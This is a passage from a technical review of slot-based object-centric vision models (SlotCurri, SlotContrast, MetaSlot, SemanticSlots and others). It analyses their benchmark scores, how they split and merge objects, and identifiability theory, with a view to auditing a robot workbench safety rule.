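The scores also depend on whether researchers compute them for each frame or over a whole video. Suppose two equally large objects swap slots halfway through a clip and the masks are otherwise perfect. FG-ARI is 100 when computed frame by frame. Over the whole clip, FG-ARI drops to about 0 and mBO drops to 33, because each slot covers each object for half the clip. Scores for whole videos therefore mix identity swaps with splitting and merging.

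Scores also depend on whether they include the background. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-State Slot Attention* that one change to slot attention raised ARI over all pixels from 53.3 to 71.2 on the synthetic MOVi-C videos, but lowered FG-ARI, which leaves out the background, from 65.5 to 57.6. They warn that degenerate predictions can exploit a blind spot in each measure, and they trust a model more if it does reasonably well on several measures than if it leads on one.

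### Scores on YouTube-VIS 2021

YouTube-VIS 2021 is a collection of internet clips in which annotators outlined the objects. Moon and colleagues trained on 2,775 videos and tested on 210, each up to 76 frames long, and computed scores over whole videos. Their model, SlotCurri, starts training with two slots and adds more where reconstruction is poor. They compared it with VideoSAUR, SlotContrast and STEVE, an early slot model for video. The table also includes their results on the synthetic MOVi-C and MOVi-E videos.

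| Model | YouTube-VIS FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS mBO | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE | 15.0 | 19.1 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 50.6 | 26.6 |
| VideoSAUR | 28.9 | 26.3 | 64.8 | 38.9 | 73.9 | 35.6 |
| SlotContrast | 38.0 | 33.7 | 69.3 | 32.7 | 82.9 | 29.2 |
| SlotCurri | 44.8 | 35.5 | 77.6 | 32.8 | 83.7 | 28.9 |

FG-ARI on real video tripled from STEVE to SlotCurri, which scored 44.8. Models A and B scored about the same in the toy example, where no object had exactly one slot of its own. Very different mixtures of errors can produce the same average, so SlotCurri probably does better than those models on many objects and worse on others.

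The toy example shows that merging fewer objects would raise FG-ARI, just as splitting fewer would. So SlotCurri's gain in FG-ARI isn't direct evidence that it splits fewer objects, although Moon and colleagues say it is. Their object-level counts, described below, are better evidence.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports FG-ARI scores on YouTube-VIS HQ of 48.8 for SlotContrast and 77.5 for a newer model, SemanticSlots. The same SlotContrast method scores about 11 points lower in the table above because the version of the data and the test settings are different.

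### Counting matched objects

For a safety rule, it is more useful to know how many objects have a matching slot. Moon and colleagues check each object in each frame for a match, at three IoU thresholds.

| Objects matched by at least one slot | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 48.0% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| SlotCurri | 52.2% | 30.3% | 7.3% |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A slot meets it by covering exactly half a hand, or a hand and a mug of the same size. An auditor might therefore call some of the objects in the 30.3% split or merged.

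If an object appears as a square 18 cm across, a mask of the right shape has an IoU of 0.5 when shifted sideways by 6 cm and 0.7 when shifted by about 3 cm. The earlier bench calculation assumed position errors of up to 3 cm. By this rough conversion, SlotCurri's masks are that accurate for about one object in fourteen.

Rules usually involve more than one object. A rule about a gripper, a hand and a hot part, for example, needs a matching slot for each. If each object has a 30.3% chance of a match and the chances are independent, all three match in 0.303³ = 2.8% of frames. For SlotContrast the figure is 1.5%. At the 0.7 threshold, SlotCurri would match all three in about 0.04% of frames.

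The chances are probably not independent, because objects in the same clip share lighting, camera movement and clutter, so successes probably cluster in easy clips. In the most favourable case, whenever one of the three objects has a matching slot, the other two do as well. All three would then be matched in 30.3% of frames, and the rule would still lack at least one matching slot in the other 69.7%.

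These percentages don't directly measure violations of the rule. A slot with an IoU of 0.4 may still be read as a hand at roughly the right position, and a good mask doesn't guarantee a correct readout. Tran and colleagues trained a small network to predict each object's class and bounding box from its slot on YouTube-VIS. With their best slots, the network predicted the right class 28.4% of the time, and its boxes had an average IoU of 0.52 with the true ones.

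A model trained for one bench with a fixed camera and a dozen kinds of object could do much better than a model for internet video. An engineer would have to repeat the count on footage from that bench before relying on such a model.

The results also depend on what the annotators count as an object. In one clip, SlotContrast splits a person into torso, head and arm. The benchmark counts this as an error because its annotations outline the whole person, but the arm slot would be more useful than a whole-person slot for checking a rule about hands.

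### How many slots does one object get?

To measure splitting, Moon and colleagues count the slots that represent each object. At the 0.5 threshold, a slot represents an object if at least half of the slot's area lies inside that object. Objects with at least one such slot had an average of 1.38 with SlotContrast and 1.26 with SlotCurri. Since each split object has at least one extra slot, SlotCurri split at most 26% of these objects, and fewer if it split some into three or more pieces.

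This supports the claim that SlotCurri splits fewer objects, but the test is easy to pass. A slot that covers only a fingertip counts as representing the hand because it lies entirely inside it, and if no other slot counts, the hand is scored as unsplit. A slot that covers the fingers and a larger area of bench doesn't count, because less than half of it lies inside the hand, so the measure misses that piece of the hand.

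The average also leaves out every object that no slot represents. Moon and colleagues exclude these objects deliberately, because including them would pull the average down and make splitting look rarer than it is. But as a result, an average close to 1 doesn't show that most objects have one slot each.

### A merging count that can't be right as printed

Moon and colleagues also measure merging by the average number of objects that each matched slot captures. They count an object as captured if its IoU with the slot reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, they report averages of 1.19 for SlotContrast and 1.15 for SlotCurri.

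Under that definition, neither number is possible in a single frame. Let m be a slot's mask, and g₁ and g₂ two objects that don't overlap. The union of m and g₁ is at least as large as m, so IoU(m, g₁) is at most the share of m that lies inside g₁. The same holds for g₂. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so:

IoU(m, g₁) + IoU(m, g₂) ≤ 1

Two objects at 0.7 would need a sum of at least 1.4, so every matched slot captures exactly one object at this threshold, and the average must be 1. At 0.5, a slot can capture two objects only if they are exactly the same size and the slot covers both completely and nothing else. That must be extremely rare, yet the printed averages are 1.21 and 1.18.

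The calculation may have used a different definition, such as counting objects that lie mostly inside a slot, which would allow values above 1 at any threshold. The averages at a threshold of 0.3 (1.23 and 1.22) are possible under the printed definition, but they presumably came from the same calculation, so it seems safer to disregard them too.

This leaves a gap in the evidence about the more dangerous error. An auditor could fill it by counting the objects that have at least half their area inside each slot. In the toy example, this gives two objects per slot for model A and one for model B.

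### Why synthetic scores look better

SlotCurri's FG-ARI is 83.7 on the synthetic MOVi-E dataset but 44.8 on real video from YouTube-VIS, so the synthetic score alone could overstate how close the binding problem is to being solved. However, its mBO is lower on MOVi-E (28.9) than on YouTube-VIS (35.5).

The likely reason is that MOVi-E has up to 23 objects per scene, many of them small, and errors on small objects lower mBO far more than FG-ARI. Moon and colleagues identify merging as the main problem on MOVi-E and show small objects that remain entangled. They attribute this partly to the coarse feature map, which has only 24 × 24 cells.

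Another cause is the number of slots. The training schedule ends with 15 slots on MOVi-E, so in a scene with 23 objects, at least eight can't have their own slot. Training can't fix this without more slots, but a model that groups the large objects well can still score above 80.

The two measures also rank the models differently. VideoSAUR has the highest mBO on both synthetic datasets but a lower FG-ARI than SlotContrast and SlotCurri. Moon and colleagues suggest that VideoSAUR's use of motion helps with the nearly rigid objects in synthetic videos. Someone choosing a model by FG-ARI on MOVi-E would pick SlotCurri, although VideoSAUR's masks fit the average object better there.

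Researchers have known for years that results on simple scenes don't carry over to real ones. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) introduced a benchmark with rich textures, which CLEVR's plain solids lack. *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023) examines whether existing unsupervised methods can segment objects in single real images at all. It shows Slot Attention segmenting three synthetic images perfectly and clearly failing on three real ones. Six images are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with the MOVi-C results described earlier, where the original method did no better than regular blocks.

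The models in the table are much better than the 2020 method, largely because they build on pretrained features. Their slots can find some objects in real video, but still only a minority at the 0.5 threshold.

### Crowded scenes and hidden objects

The 2026 tests closest to busy workplace conditions used OVIS, a set of real videos with crowded scenes, severe occlusion and clips of up to 500 frames. In *TSA*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested several slot models on OVIS with 22 slots each. They also introduced a method, also called TSA, that freezes a slot while its object appears to be out of view.

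Besides FG-ARI and mBO, they report IDF1, a tracking score that pairs each real object with at most one slot for the whole video, then measures how often the two appear together. In its usual form, a mask counts only if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5. SmoothSA in the table, another recent slot model, had the highest FG-ARI among the earlier methods.

| Model on OVIS | FG-ARI | mBO | IDF1 |
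|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 23.4 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| SlotContrast | 24.3 | 16.1 | 1.5 |
| SmoothSA | 34.4 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| TSA | 61.2 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

An IDF1 of 1.5 means that SlotContrast almost never keeps a well-fitting mask on the same object through a crowded clip. Poorly fitting masks also lower the score, so a low score doesn't show that the slots constantly swap objects. For a rule that depends on an object's history, such as the one about the hot part from the heater, it hardly matters whether swaps or poor masks caused the low score.

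TSA is a large improvement, but an IDF1 of 36.9 is still far from meeting the second audit requirement, that a slot stay with its object. Nguyen and colleagues broke the results down by how long objects disappeared, using one trained copy of each model. TSA's IDF1 was 38.9 for objects that never disappeared and 22.0 for those that disappeared for more than 20 frames. SlotContrast scored 0.7 and 0.3 on the same two groups.

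SlotContrast scored 0.7 on objects that never disappeared, which suggests that occlusion of the tracked object isn't the main cause of the model's failures. Crowding, small objects and poor masks may each contribute, but the scores don't separate their effects.

Driving footage would be another good test, since a rule about pedestrians has to cover small, distant people. There seem to be no recent object-level counts for slots on such footage. In earlier results on KITTI, DINOSAUR had a high FG-ARI despite failing on small, distant objects, so a high score may not mean that slots capture distant pedestrians.

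### Rare objects and long failures

An average over 210 videos is a poor measure of how a model handles rare objects. If gloved hands appear in only one video and the model fails completely on it, the average falls by at most half a point, assuming every video counts equally. That drop would be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, since SlotCurri's FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of gloved hands, an auditor would need about 300 independent examples with no misses.

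Averages also don't show how long each failure lasts. In a minute of bench video at ten frames a second, a hand might be in view throughout and have a matching slot in 30.3% of the 600 frames. If the matched frames are spread evenly, the hand is never without a slot for more than about a third of a second, and a tracker might bridge the gaps. If they all come at the start, the hand has no matching slot for the last 42 seconds.

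The 30.3% could also mean that the model matches some objects in nearly every frame and others in none. If hands belong to the second group, the rule never works for them, however well the model matches cars and dogs. An audit therefore needs separate results for each kind of object named in the rule, measured at the sizes at which it will appear on camera. It also needs the longest run of consecutive frames in which such an object had no matching slot.

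## Why do slots split and merge objects, and can training prevent it?

Training rewards slots for reconstructing the image, and giving each object its own slot is only one way to do that well. Suppose the bench camera sees a toolbox and a hand that is just entering the picture. The toolbox covers 100 patches, half red lid and half grey base. The hand covers 4 patches and shares a slot with 200 patches of bare bench. For simplicity, assume each patch has one feature value and each slot reconstructs all its patches with a single number.

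If the lid and the base differ by 2, the toolbox slot is off by 1 on every patch, for a total squared error of 100. If the hand differs from the bench by 4, the best single number for both leaves a total squared error of about 63. With one spare slot, the model can remove the error of 100 by splitting the toolbox or the error of about 63 by separating the hand from the bench. Training therefore favours splitting the toolbox and leaving the hand merged with the bench.

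In practice, slots hold many numbers and decoders can vary their output from patch to patch, so the trade-off is less clear-cut. But Moon and colleagues describe the same pressure in video models, where reconstruction generally improves as the number of slots grows.

### Too many slots and too few

Zimmermann and colleagues measured this effect with 225 Slot Attention configurations on CLEVR. They varied the number of slots separately for training and testing, and trained three copies of each model. CLEVR scenes contain up to ten objects, so eleven slots are enough for the objects and the background.

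Models trained with far more than eleven slots split objects. Their precision stayed high while their recall fell, which indicates splitting. The pieces were often recognisable parts, such as the separate sides of a cube. Models trained with far too few slots both merged and split objects.

Changing the number of slots after training did not fix either fault. A model that has learned to represent the sides of cubes apparently doesn't start representing whole cubes when it gets fewer slots. Models trained with about eleven slots coped well with extra slots at test time but merged objects when they had fewer.

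Based on this result, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest training on selected scenes with a known maximum number of objects, then allowing more slots at test time. An engineer could do this on the bench by recording training footage with, say, at most ten objects in view. However, the evidence for adding slots at test time comes from CLEVR's plain solids. The broader finding, that too many or too few slots harm binding, also held for two other slot models on four more datasets.

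An engineer can't find the right number of slots from reconstruction quality. Across the configurations, it correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the adjusted Rand index, because splitting objects improves both reconstruction and precision. The model that reconstructs the bench most accurately could therefore be one that splits every object on it.

Changing the training task helped more. Zimmermann and colleagues trained Slot Attention on scenes with three camera views, asking it to predict a view it had not received instead of reconstructing the one it had. Five slots were enough for these scenes, and splitting became noticeable only with far too many, such as 48. They argue that the parts of an object never change viewpoint separately, so splitting them gives the model no advantage. A second camera over the bench could make this kind of training possible, as long as the engineer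 knows where both cameras are.

### Removing the spare slots

Several methods start with too many slots and then reduce the number for each scene. AdaSlot (Fan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) learns which slots to keep. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say in *MetaSlot* that AdaSlot does not improve on standard Slot Attention on real-world datasets, although AdaSlot competes with their own method. SOLV (Aydemir, Xie and Güney, 2023) works on video and merges similar slots by clustering them.

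Moon and colleagues argue that merging slots afterwards can fail in models such as SlotContrast. SlotContrast's loss makes different slots less similar, so two slots that hold halves of the same object may no longer be similar enough to merge.

MetaSlot finds duplicate slots with a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors learned from the whole dataset. It runs slot attention once and matches each slot to the nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, MetaSlot keeps one and masks out the rest. The matched prototypes become the starting slots for a second run.

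This removes duplicates when two slots hold parts of one train. But Liu and colleagues also show that prototypes correspond to kinds of object, such as trucks, keyboards and people. Two people in the same picture could match the same prototype, and MetaSlot would then keep a starting slot for only one of them. An auditor should test MetaSlot on footage with two similar hands before relying on it.

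VideoSAUR's scores raise the concern that more objects may have shared a slot once MetaSlot was added. On the high-quality version of YouTube-VIS, FG-ARI rose from 49.0 to 67.3 and mBO from 30.8 to 33.7, but mean IoU (mIoU) fell from 30.1 to 28.3. mIoU normally pairs each object with a different slot, while mBO can match two objects to the same slot, so sharing can lower mIoU without lowering mBO. The gap between the two measures grew from 0.7 to 5.4 points.

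Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, combine overlapping slots instead of discarding them. If p(n) and q(n) are the shares of patch n that go to two slots, their overlap is:

overlap = Σ_n p(n) · q(n) / Σ_n [ p(n) + q(n) − p(n) · q(n) ]

The method merges the pair of slots with the highest overlap by adding their masks and averaging their vectors, weighted by how much of the image each slot covers. It repeats this until no overlap exceeds a threshold set from the overlaps measured during training.

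If two slots each take half of every patch on a hand, their overlap is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, the highest value possible. If the fingers and palm are equally large, and one slot takes 90% of each finger patch and 10% of each palm patch while the other takes the rest, the overlap is only 0.10. If the slots share no patches, it is 0. The method should therefore work best when slots share patches, and it could miss an object whose parts are assigned to separate slots with little overlap.

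Chatzisavvas and colleagues raised DINOSAUR's mBO on PASCAL VOC photographs from 44.0 to 46.0 by merging overlapping slots in an already trained model, and to 47.8 by including merging in training. Switching off the overlapping slots instead of merging them gave almost no gain, so the improvement did not come from having fewer slots alone. The method handles still images, including single frames from video datasets, so these tests don't show whether merged slots stay stable over time.

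### Why FG-ARI can reward merging

Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave FG-ARI out of their comparisons because it favours merged objects. In one of their tests on MOVi-E, slot merging raised FG-ARI from 32.2 to 64.1. By contrast, adding the method to SPOT, a later relative of DINOSAUR, raised mBO on MOVi-E only from 40.1 to 41.4.

Large objects dominate FG-ARI because it counts pairs of pixels. Splitting a 1,000-pixel object in half separates 250,000 pairs that belong together, while merging two 100-pixel objects wrongly joins only 10,000 pairs and so lowers the score far less. A method can therefore raise FG-ARI a lot by keeping a few large objects whole, even if it merges many small ones.

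Gains in FG-ARI alone are therefore weak evidence that a remedy suits the bench. Moon and colleagues rely on this measure to compare remedies for splitting. On single frames from MOVi-E, AdaSlot scores 76.7, SOLV 80.8 and SlotCurri 84.9. The first two scores come from the AdaSlot and SOLV papers, so the models may also have been trained under different conditions.

### Starting with two slots

SlotCurri is designed to prevent splitting by using few slots early in training. On YouTube-VIS, it uses two slots for the first 10% of training, three until the 25% mark, and seven after that. With only two slots, the model has to learn broad regions first. Moon and colleagues expect coherent regions to stay in their slots when new slots are added, and mixed regions to split more easily.

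To decide where new slots go, SlotCurri calculates how much of the reconstruction error each existing slot k is responsible for:

δ(k) = Σ α(k, t, h, w) · error(t, h, w)

Here α is the slot's weight in the decoder at position (h, w) in frame t, and the sum is over all positions and frames. The method then divides the new slots in proportion to δ.

Suppose the model has three slots, which account for 65%, 25% and 10% of the error, and four new slots to divide among them in proportion to error. The exact shares are 2.6, 1.0 and 0.4. SlotCurri rounds these down to 2, 1 and 0, then gives the remaining new slot to the share with the largest remainder, which makes the division 3, 1 and 0. If the first slot held the arm, a hand, a mug and the tray, that slot and its three new ones would be enough for all four.

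Each new slot starts as a copy of its parent plus a random shift about a fifth as long as the distance from the parent to its nearest neighbour. Without the shift, the copies would be identical and might divide the same object. The method is fairly sensitive to the shift's length. Making it 50% longer lowered FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS from 44.8 to 40.2.

SlotCurri also adds a loss that compares local contrast in the reconstructed and real features, which sharpens the boundaries between slots. At test time, the model goes through the video forwards and then backwards, so that the early frames can use information from later ones. Moon and colleagues tested SlotCurri's parts by adding them to their own rerun of SlotContrast.

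| Model on YouTube-VIS | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, rerun | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Slots added gradually, with random starts | 38.8 | 32.3 |
| Slots added gradually, where error is high | 42.6 | 33.7 |
| The same, with the extra loss | 43.6 | 35.2 |
| The same, with the backward pass (full SlotCurri) | 44.8 | 35.5 |

Placing slots where error is high accounts for much of the 8.7-point gain. The gain is 6.8 points when measured from SlotContrast's published score of 38.0. Timing also matters, since a schedule that ended with the same number of slots but added most of them at the first expansion scored only 38.2.

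The FG-ARI of 44.8 requires the entire clip because the backward pass starts at the last frame, and a robot acting in real time can't wait for that frame. When Moon and colleagues limited the backward pass to groups of three frames, which would suit live video, FG-ARI was 43.9, barely above the 43.6 without a backward pass.

SlotCurri tolerates spare slots better than SlotContrast. On MOVi-C, going from 11 to 15 slots lowered SlotContrast's FG-ARI from 69.3 to 61.8, but SlotCurri's only from 77.6 to 74.8. SlotCurri's mBO rose slightly over the same range, so merging small objects probably doesn't fully explain the smaller drop.

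Small objects still get merged, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge, and the way SlotCurri places new slots probably contributes. Suppose a hand covers 1% of the patches, and the error on each of them is five times the average. The hand then accounts for 5% of the total error, so when there are four new slots to place, it adds only 0.2 to its slot's share of them. A large patterned toolbox could easily add more.

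Dividing each slot's error by its area would remove this disadvantage. Moon and colleagues tried it on YouTube-VIS, and FG-ARI fell to 40.4. Heads and torsos often ended up in different slots, and nearly empty slots could get very high scores from a little noise. They suggest that mixing the two criteria might work better for scenes with many small objects, but leave this to future work.

### When two people share a slot

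A perfect number of slots would still not guarantee one slot per person. Slot attention assigns patches by comparing features, and pretrained features tend to be similar for objects of the same kind. For patch a on one hand and patch b on another, the scores for slot j differ by:

[ k(a) − k(b) ] · q(slot j) / √D

If the two patches have nearly the same features, this difference is small for every slot, so the slot that captures the first hand will probably capture the second too. Only position information or a visible difference, such as a glove, can put the hands in separate slots.

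Most slot models built on DINO use only its last layer, which holds less information about position than earlier layers do. Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) explain in *MUFASA* that DINO's early layers mainly encode position, while later layers increasingly encode what things are. Using an early layer instead would keep more of the position information, but its features are too coarse to segment objects well.

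MUFASA runs slot attention on each of the last four layers and combines the results. In one picture, the slots from the tenth layer merge a dog with a person, while those from later layers separate them but add some background. The combined mask captures the dog and the person in separate slots.

Judging by the overall scores, MUFASA seems to help more with kinds of object than with individuals. Bock and colleagues report mBO for individual objects and for classes, where all the people in a photograph count as one region. Adding MUFASA to DINOSAUR on COCO raised the class score from 39.7 to 43.0 but the individual score only from 31.6 to 32.7. They list the model's tendency to put several people in one slot as a limitation, which they consider common to object-centric models in general.

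The decoder affects this too, since DINOSAUR's Transformer decoder groups related objects more than its MLP decoder does. In the comparison by Bock and colleagues, switching from the MLP to the Transformer raised the class score on COCO by 8.8 points and the individual score by 3.9. Much of the Transformer's advantage was therefore in finding regions of the right class.

### Slots that don't store position

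SemanticSlots, published in August 2026, uses this existing Transformer decoder on video and has by far the best masks of the models in its comparison. Sabri and colleagues contributed the observation that slots trained with the decoder can find the same objects after those objects have moved.

An MLP decoder receives only the slots, so to redraw a mug in the right place, it needs a slot that stores the mug's location as well as its appearance. If the mug moves but the slot doesn't change, the decoder draws the mug in its old place.

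The Transformer decoder predicts the features of the patches one at a time. For patch i in frame t, it uses the slots together with the real features of all earlier patches in that frame:

ĥ(t, i) = Decoder(slots, h(t, 1), …, h(t, i − 1))

The decoder predicts each patch by attending to the slots, and these attention weights serve as the masks. It can infer much of the layout from the earlier patches, so the slot mainly has to supply what the object looks like. The predicted features are needed only for training.

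Sabri and colleagues tested the idea by computing slots from the first frame of a video and keeping them fixed for the next 36 frames. mBO fell by only 1.4% with the Transformer decoder, but by 19.5% with an MLP decoder and 14.7% with SlotMixer, the decoder that VideoSAUR uses.

This lets SemanticSlots train on single images, without a tracker or a loss that links frames. On the high-quality version of YouTube-VIS, fixed slots reached an mBO of 60.8. Rerunning slot attention on every frame raised the score to 62.8, because this captures objects that appear late and improves slots that started with a blurred or partly hidden object.

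In the same comparison, SlotContrast scored 34.5 and the best earlier model, RandSF.Q, scored 41.5. Sabri and colleagues took these baseline scores from another paper, so different settings may explain part of their model's lead. Their own experiments are a better test of the decoder. When they removed its access to the frame's features but kept the rest of its basic design, mBO fell from 62.8 to 40.0.

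VideoSAUR with the new decoder scored 59.8, compared with 31.4 for the original VideoSAUR in the main comparison. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the decoder, and dropping the video training adds only about three more points.

The advantage is smaller in crowded scenes. SemanticSlots has an mBO of 36.4 on MOVi-C and 35.5 on MOVi-D, two synthetic datasets with many objects per scene. Its FG-ARI on both is about one point below RandSF.Q's. A bench covered in tools may resemble these scenes more than a typical internet clip does.

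### What an auditor can read from SemanticSlots

An auditor should get the hand's position from the mask, since training no longer does much to make the slot store it. A result from Chatzisavvas and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained small networks to predict object centres from DINOSAUR's slots on PASCAL VOC, apparently using the Transformer version. The predictions explained only about 25% of the variation in horizontal position, or about 27% with slot merging, which is too imprecise for the bench rule.

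Reading the mask works for the current frame, where the decoder can locate a hand from the features of a real image. A planner that needs the hand's position eight steps from now has no such image, so a world model built on these slots would have to predict the future features or masks as well. Slot-JEPA, described earlier, is one design that predicts masks while keeping the contents of its slots fixed.

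Better masks also do not identify which worker's hand a slot represents. A slot in SemanticSlots acts like a search for objects with a certain appearance. If one worker's hand leaves the picture and another's enters, the same slot may find the second hand, with no sign in the slot of the change. If two hands are in view, both can match the slot. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be ambiguous when a scene contains identical entities, and suggest combining it with motion information.

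On the real videos of YouTube-VIS, SemanticSlots' mBO is 2.3 points above its mIoU, while SlotContrast's two scores differ by 0.1. As with MetaSlot, the wider gap suggests that more objects share their best slot in SemanticSlots. The effect is small, and on the synthetic datasets the gap is the same for both models.

A faster variant recomputes the slots only when a frame contains enough patches that don't resemble any existing slot. It can detect a skateboarder entering an empty street, but it would probably miss a second bare hand on the bench, because that hand's patches would closely match the first hand's slot. An auditor who wants every hand covered should use the version that updates on every frame, which takes 69.5 milliseconds per video instead of 60.8.

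Even then, the auditor needs another step to separate the hands. Software could divide a slot's mask into connected regions, treat each region as one hand, and use motion to follow the regions from frame to frame. This would give a sensible count while the hands are apart. When the hands touch or cross, their regions join, and the tracker can't reliably match regions to hands after they separate. For the rule about the hot steel part, a mismatch would be as dangerous as an identity swap between slots.

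### A person, or a head and a torso

Some splitting and merging comes from disagreement about what counts as an object. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a tree, which is one object to someone counting trees, while someone counting leaves needs one object per leaf. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* also notes that grouping is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on scale and level of detail.

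A reconstruction loss has no information about which level a safety rule needs. In practice, the number of slots sets the level, but one number applies to the whole image, so the level can vary within it. A worker leaning over the bench may fill half the picture and get separate slots for head, torso and arm, while another at the back of the room may share a slot with a chair.

The bench can also need two levels at once, hands for the distance rule and whole people for the limit on how many people are in the cell. If a hand has its own slot, checking that limit requires knowing that the hand and the torso belong to the same person. Ordinary slots form a flat list with no record of which parts belong together. Moon and colleagues list slot hierarchies at several scales as future work.

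Training on new camera views discourages splitting because the parts of an object change together when the viewpoint changes. But in a still scene, a hand and its arm also change together, so this training might favour one slot for both, which is wrong under the bench rule.

### Depth, boxes and language

The most direct way to set the level is to specify the objects for the model. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by giving SAVi a bounding box for each object in the first frame. On MOVi-A, a simple synthetic dataset, the boxes reduced splitting without increasing merging. On the more realistic MOVi-C, they reduced both errors. Requiring the model to predict the boxes in the last frame as well made it even less sensitive to spare slots. Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such annotations only partly solve the problem.

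SAVi++ uses depth, which can come from a laser scanner on a car. Depth helps separate objects of similar colour. For example, a gloved hand 15 cm above a bench of the same colour is easy to miss in an ordinary image but obvious in a depth map. Depth helps less when the hand lies flat on the bench or grips a mug, because the surfaces are then at nearly the same depth. It also doesn't show whether the hand and the arm are one object.

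*Bridging the Gap* points out that most real-world image collections have no depth or motion information, so methods that depend on it can't train on them. This is a serious drawback for a general model but a minor one for a single bench, where an engineer can install a depth camera and record new footage.

CTRL-O (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set the level of detail more directly, by describing in words which object a slot should represent. For the bench, a user could ask for "hand" when checking the distance rule and "person" when checking the limit on people. The word "hand" still doesn't distinguish two hands, although a longer description, such as "the hand holding the screwdriver", might.

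These methods give up part of the original aim of discovering objects without being told what they are. That is a reasonable trade for an audit, because the specification has to define "hand" anyway, and a prompt or a set of boxes can give the model that definition. But each new concept takes extra work and adds assumptions to check. For example, an auditor would have to test whether the "hand" slot still captures a hand in a thick glove, or one with only two fingers in view.

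Supervision also helps least with objects nobody expected. If a worker's long hair falls across the gripper's path and nobody wrote a rule or prompt for hair, the model's use of its unassigned slots still determines whether the hair gets one.

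## Can it be proved that each slot will hold one object?

Researchers have proved that each slot will hold one object, but only for scenes much simpler than a workbench. Several theorems since 2023 show that if the images come from a specified kind of generator and training reaches its exact optimum, then each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true object, up to reordering. Real video violates at least one assumption of each theorem.

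Suppose an unknown generator f draws an image x from K objects, each with its own list of properties z_k, so that x = f(z_1, …, z_K). An encoder turns the image into learned slots ẑ_1, …, ẑ_K. The slots are identified if every object k has exactly one slot j with

ẑ_j = h_k(z_k)

where h_k is smooth and invertible. On the bench, moving the mug could then never change the hand's slot, because that slot depends on the hand alone. The slot would also contain everything the generator uses to draw the hand. But h_k could be any such function, so an engineer would still need a readout to get centimetres.

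Reconstruction alone can't guarantee that each slot will hold one object, because an encoder that scrambles the objects' properties and a decoder that unscrambles them also reproduce every image perfectly. A proof therefore has to assume restrictions on either the generator or the distribution of the properties.

### Two sprites that don't overlap

Take two sprites, small pictures that a program pastes into a scene. Each shows a piece of tinted film on a light table. Film A lets through a share a of the light and film B a share b, both strictly between 0 and 1. Each film folds over at one end, where light passes through it twice. A four-pixel camera records:

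| Pixel | Brightness | Change per unit of a | Change per unit of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (film A) | a | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (film A, folded) | a² | 2a | 0 |
| 3 (film B) | b | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (film B, folded) | b² | 0 | 2b |

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe their result in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* as the first of this kind for objects. This scene satisfies its two main assumptions. The first assumption, compositionality, is that no pixel depends on two objects. If I_k is the set of pixels n with ∂f_n/∂z_k ≠ 0, then I_k ∩ I_j = ∅ for any two objects k and j. In the table, every row has a zero in one of the last two columns.

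The other assumption, irreducibility, is that the parts of an object share information. For any division of an object's pixels into two groups S₁ and S₂:

rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

J(S) is the table of derivatives for the pixels in S, and its rank is the number of independent ways those pixels can change. The left side can never exceed the right, so the condition only rules out equality. Pixels 1 and 2 can each change in one way, and together they can also change in only one way because a determines both. Since 1 is less than 2, film A is irreducible.

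The theorem also requires f to be smooth and invertible. If the learned encoder is also smooth and invertible, and its inverse (the decoder) is compositional, then the slots are identified. The objects' properties don't have to be statistically independent, so hands and mugs may appear together more often than they would by chance.

The proof counts how many numbers the slots need. Suppose each slot holds one number, and slot 1 draws pixels 1 and 3 while slot 2 draws pixels 2 and 4. Each slot then needs both a and b. That takes four numbers, but the two slots hold only two in total, so the only division that fits is to give each film its own slot.

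This argument fails if the slots have spare room. With two numbers per slot, each slot could store both a and b, and the mixed division above would reproduce every image without any pixel depending on two slots. Slots in real models usually have plenty of spare room. Those in the 2020 model, for example, hold 64 numbers each.

Brady and colleagues (2023) tested the theorem on 180 small models and artificial data with two, three or five objects. They measured violations of compositionality with a contrast, which multiplies each pixel's sensitivities to the two slots in every pair and adds up the products. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast identified the objects well, while models that failed to reduce the contrast did worse.

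### The same sprites with a shadow

Now suppose film A also stands between the lamp and pixel 3. Only a fraction a of the light reaches that part of film B, so pixel 3 becomes ab. Its derivative is b with respect to a and a with respect to b. Both are nonzero, so compositionality fails. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the generator's contrast rises from 0 to 0.4.

With one number per slot, no compositional decoder can reproduce these images exactly. Pixel 1 forces one slot to encode a, pixel 4 forces the other to encode b, and pixel 3 depends on both, which a compositional decoder does not allow. The values a and b would still work well as slots, but the theorem no longer guarantees that training will find them.

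Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect one pixel, provided that their contributions add up:

f(z) = Σ_k f_k(z_k)

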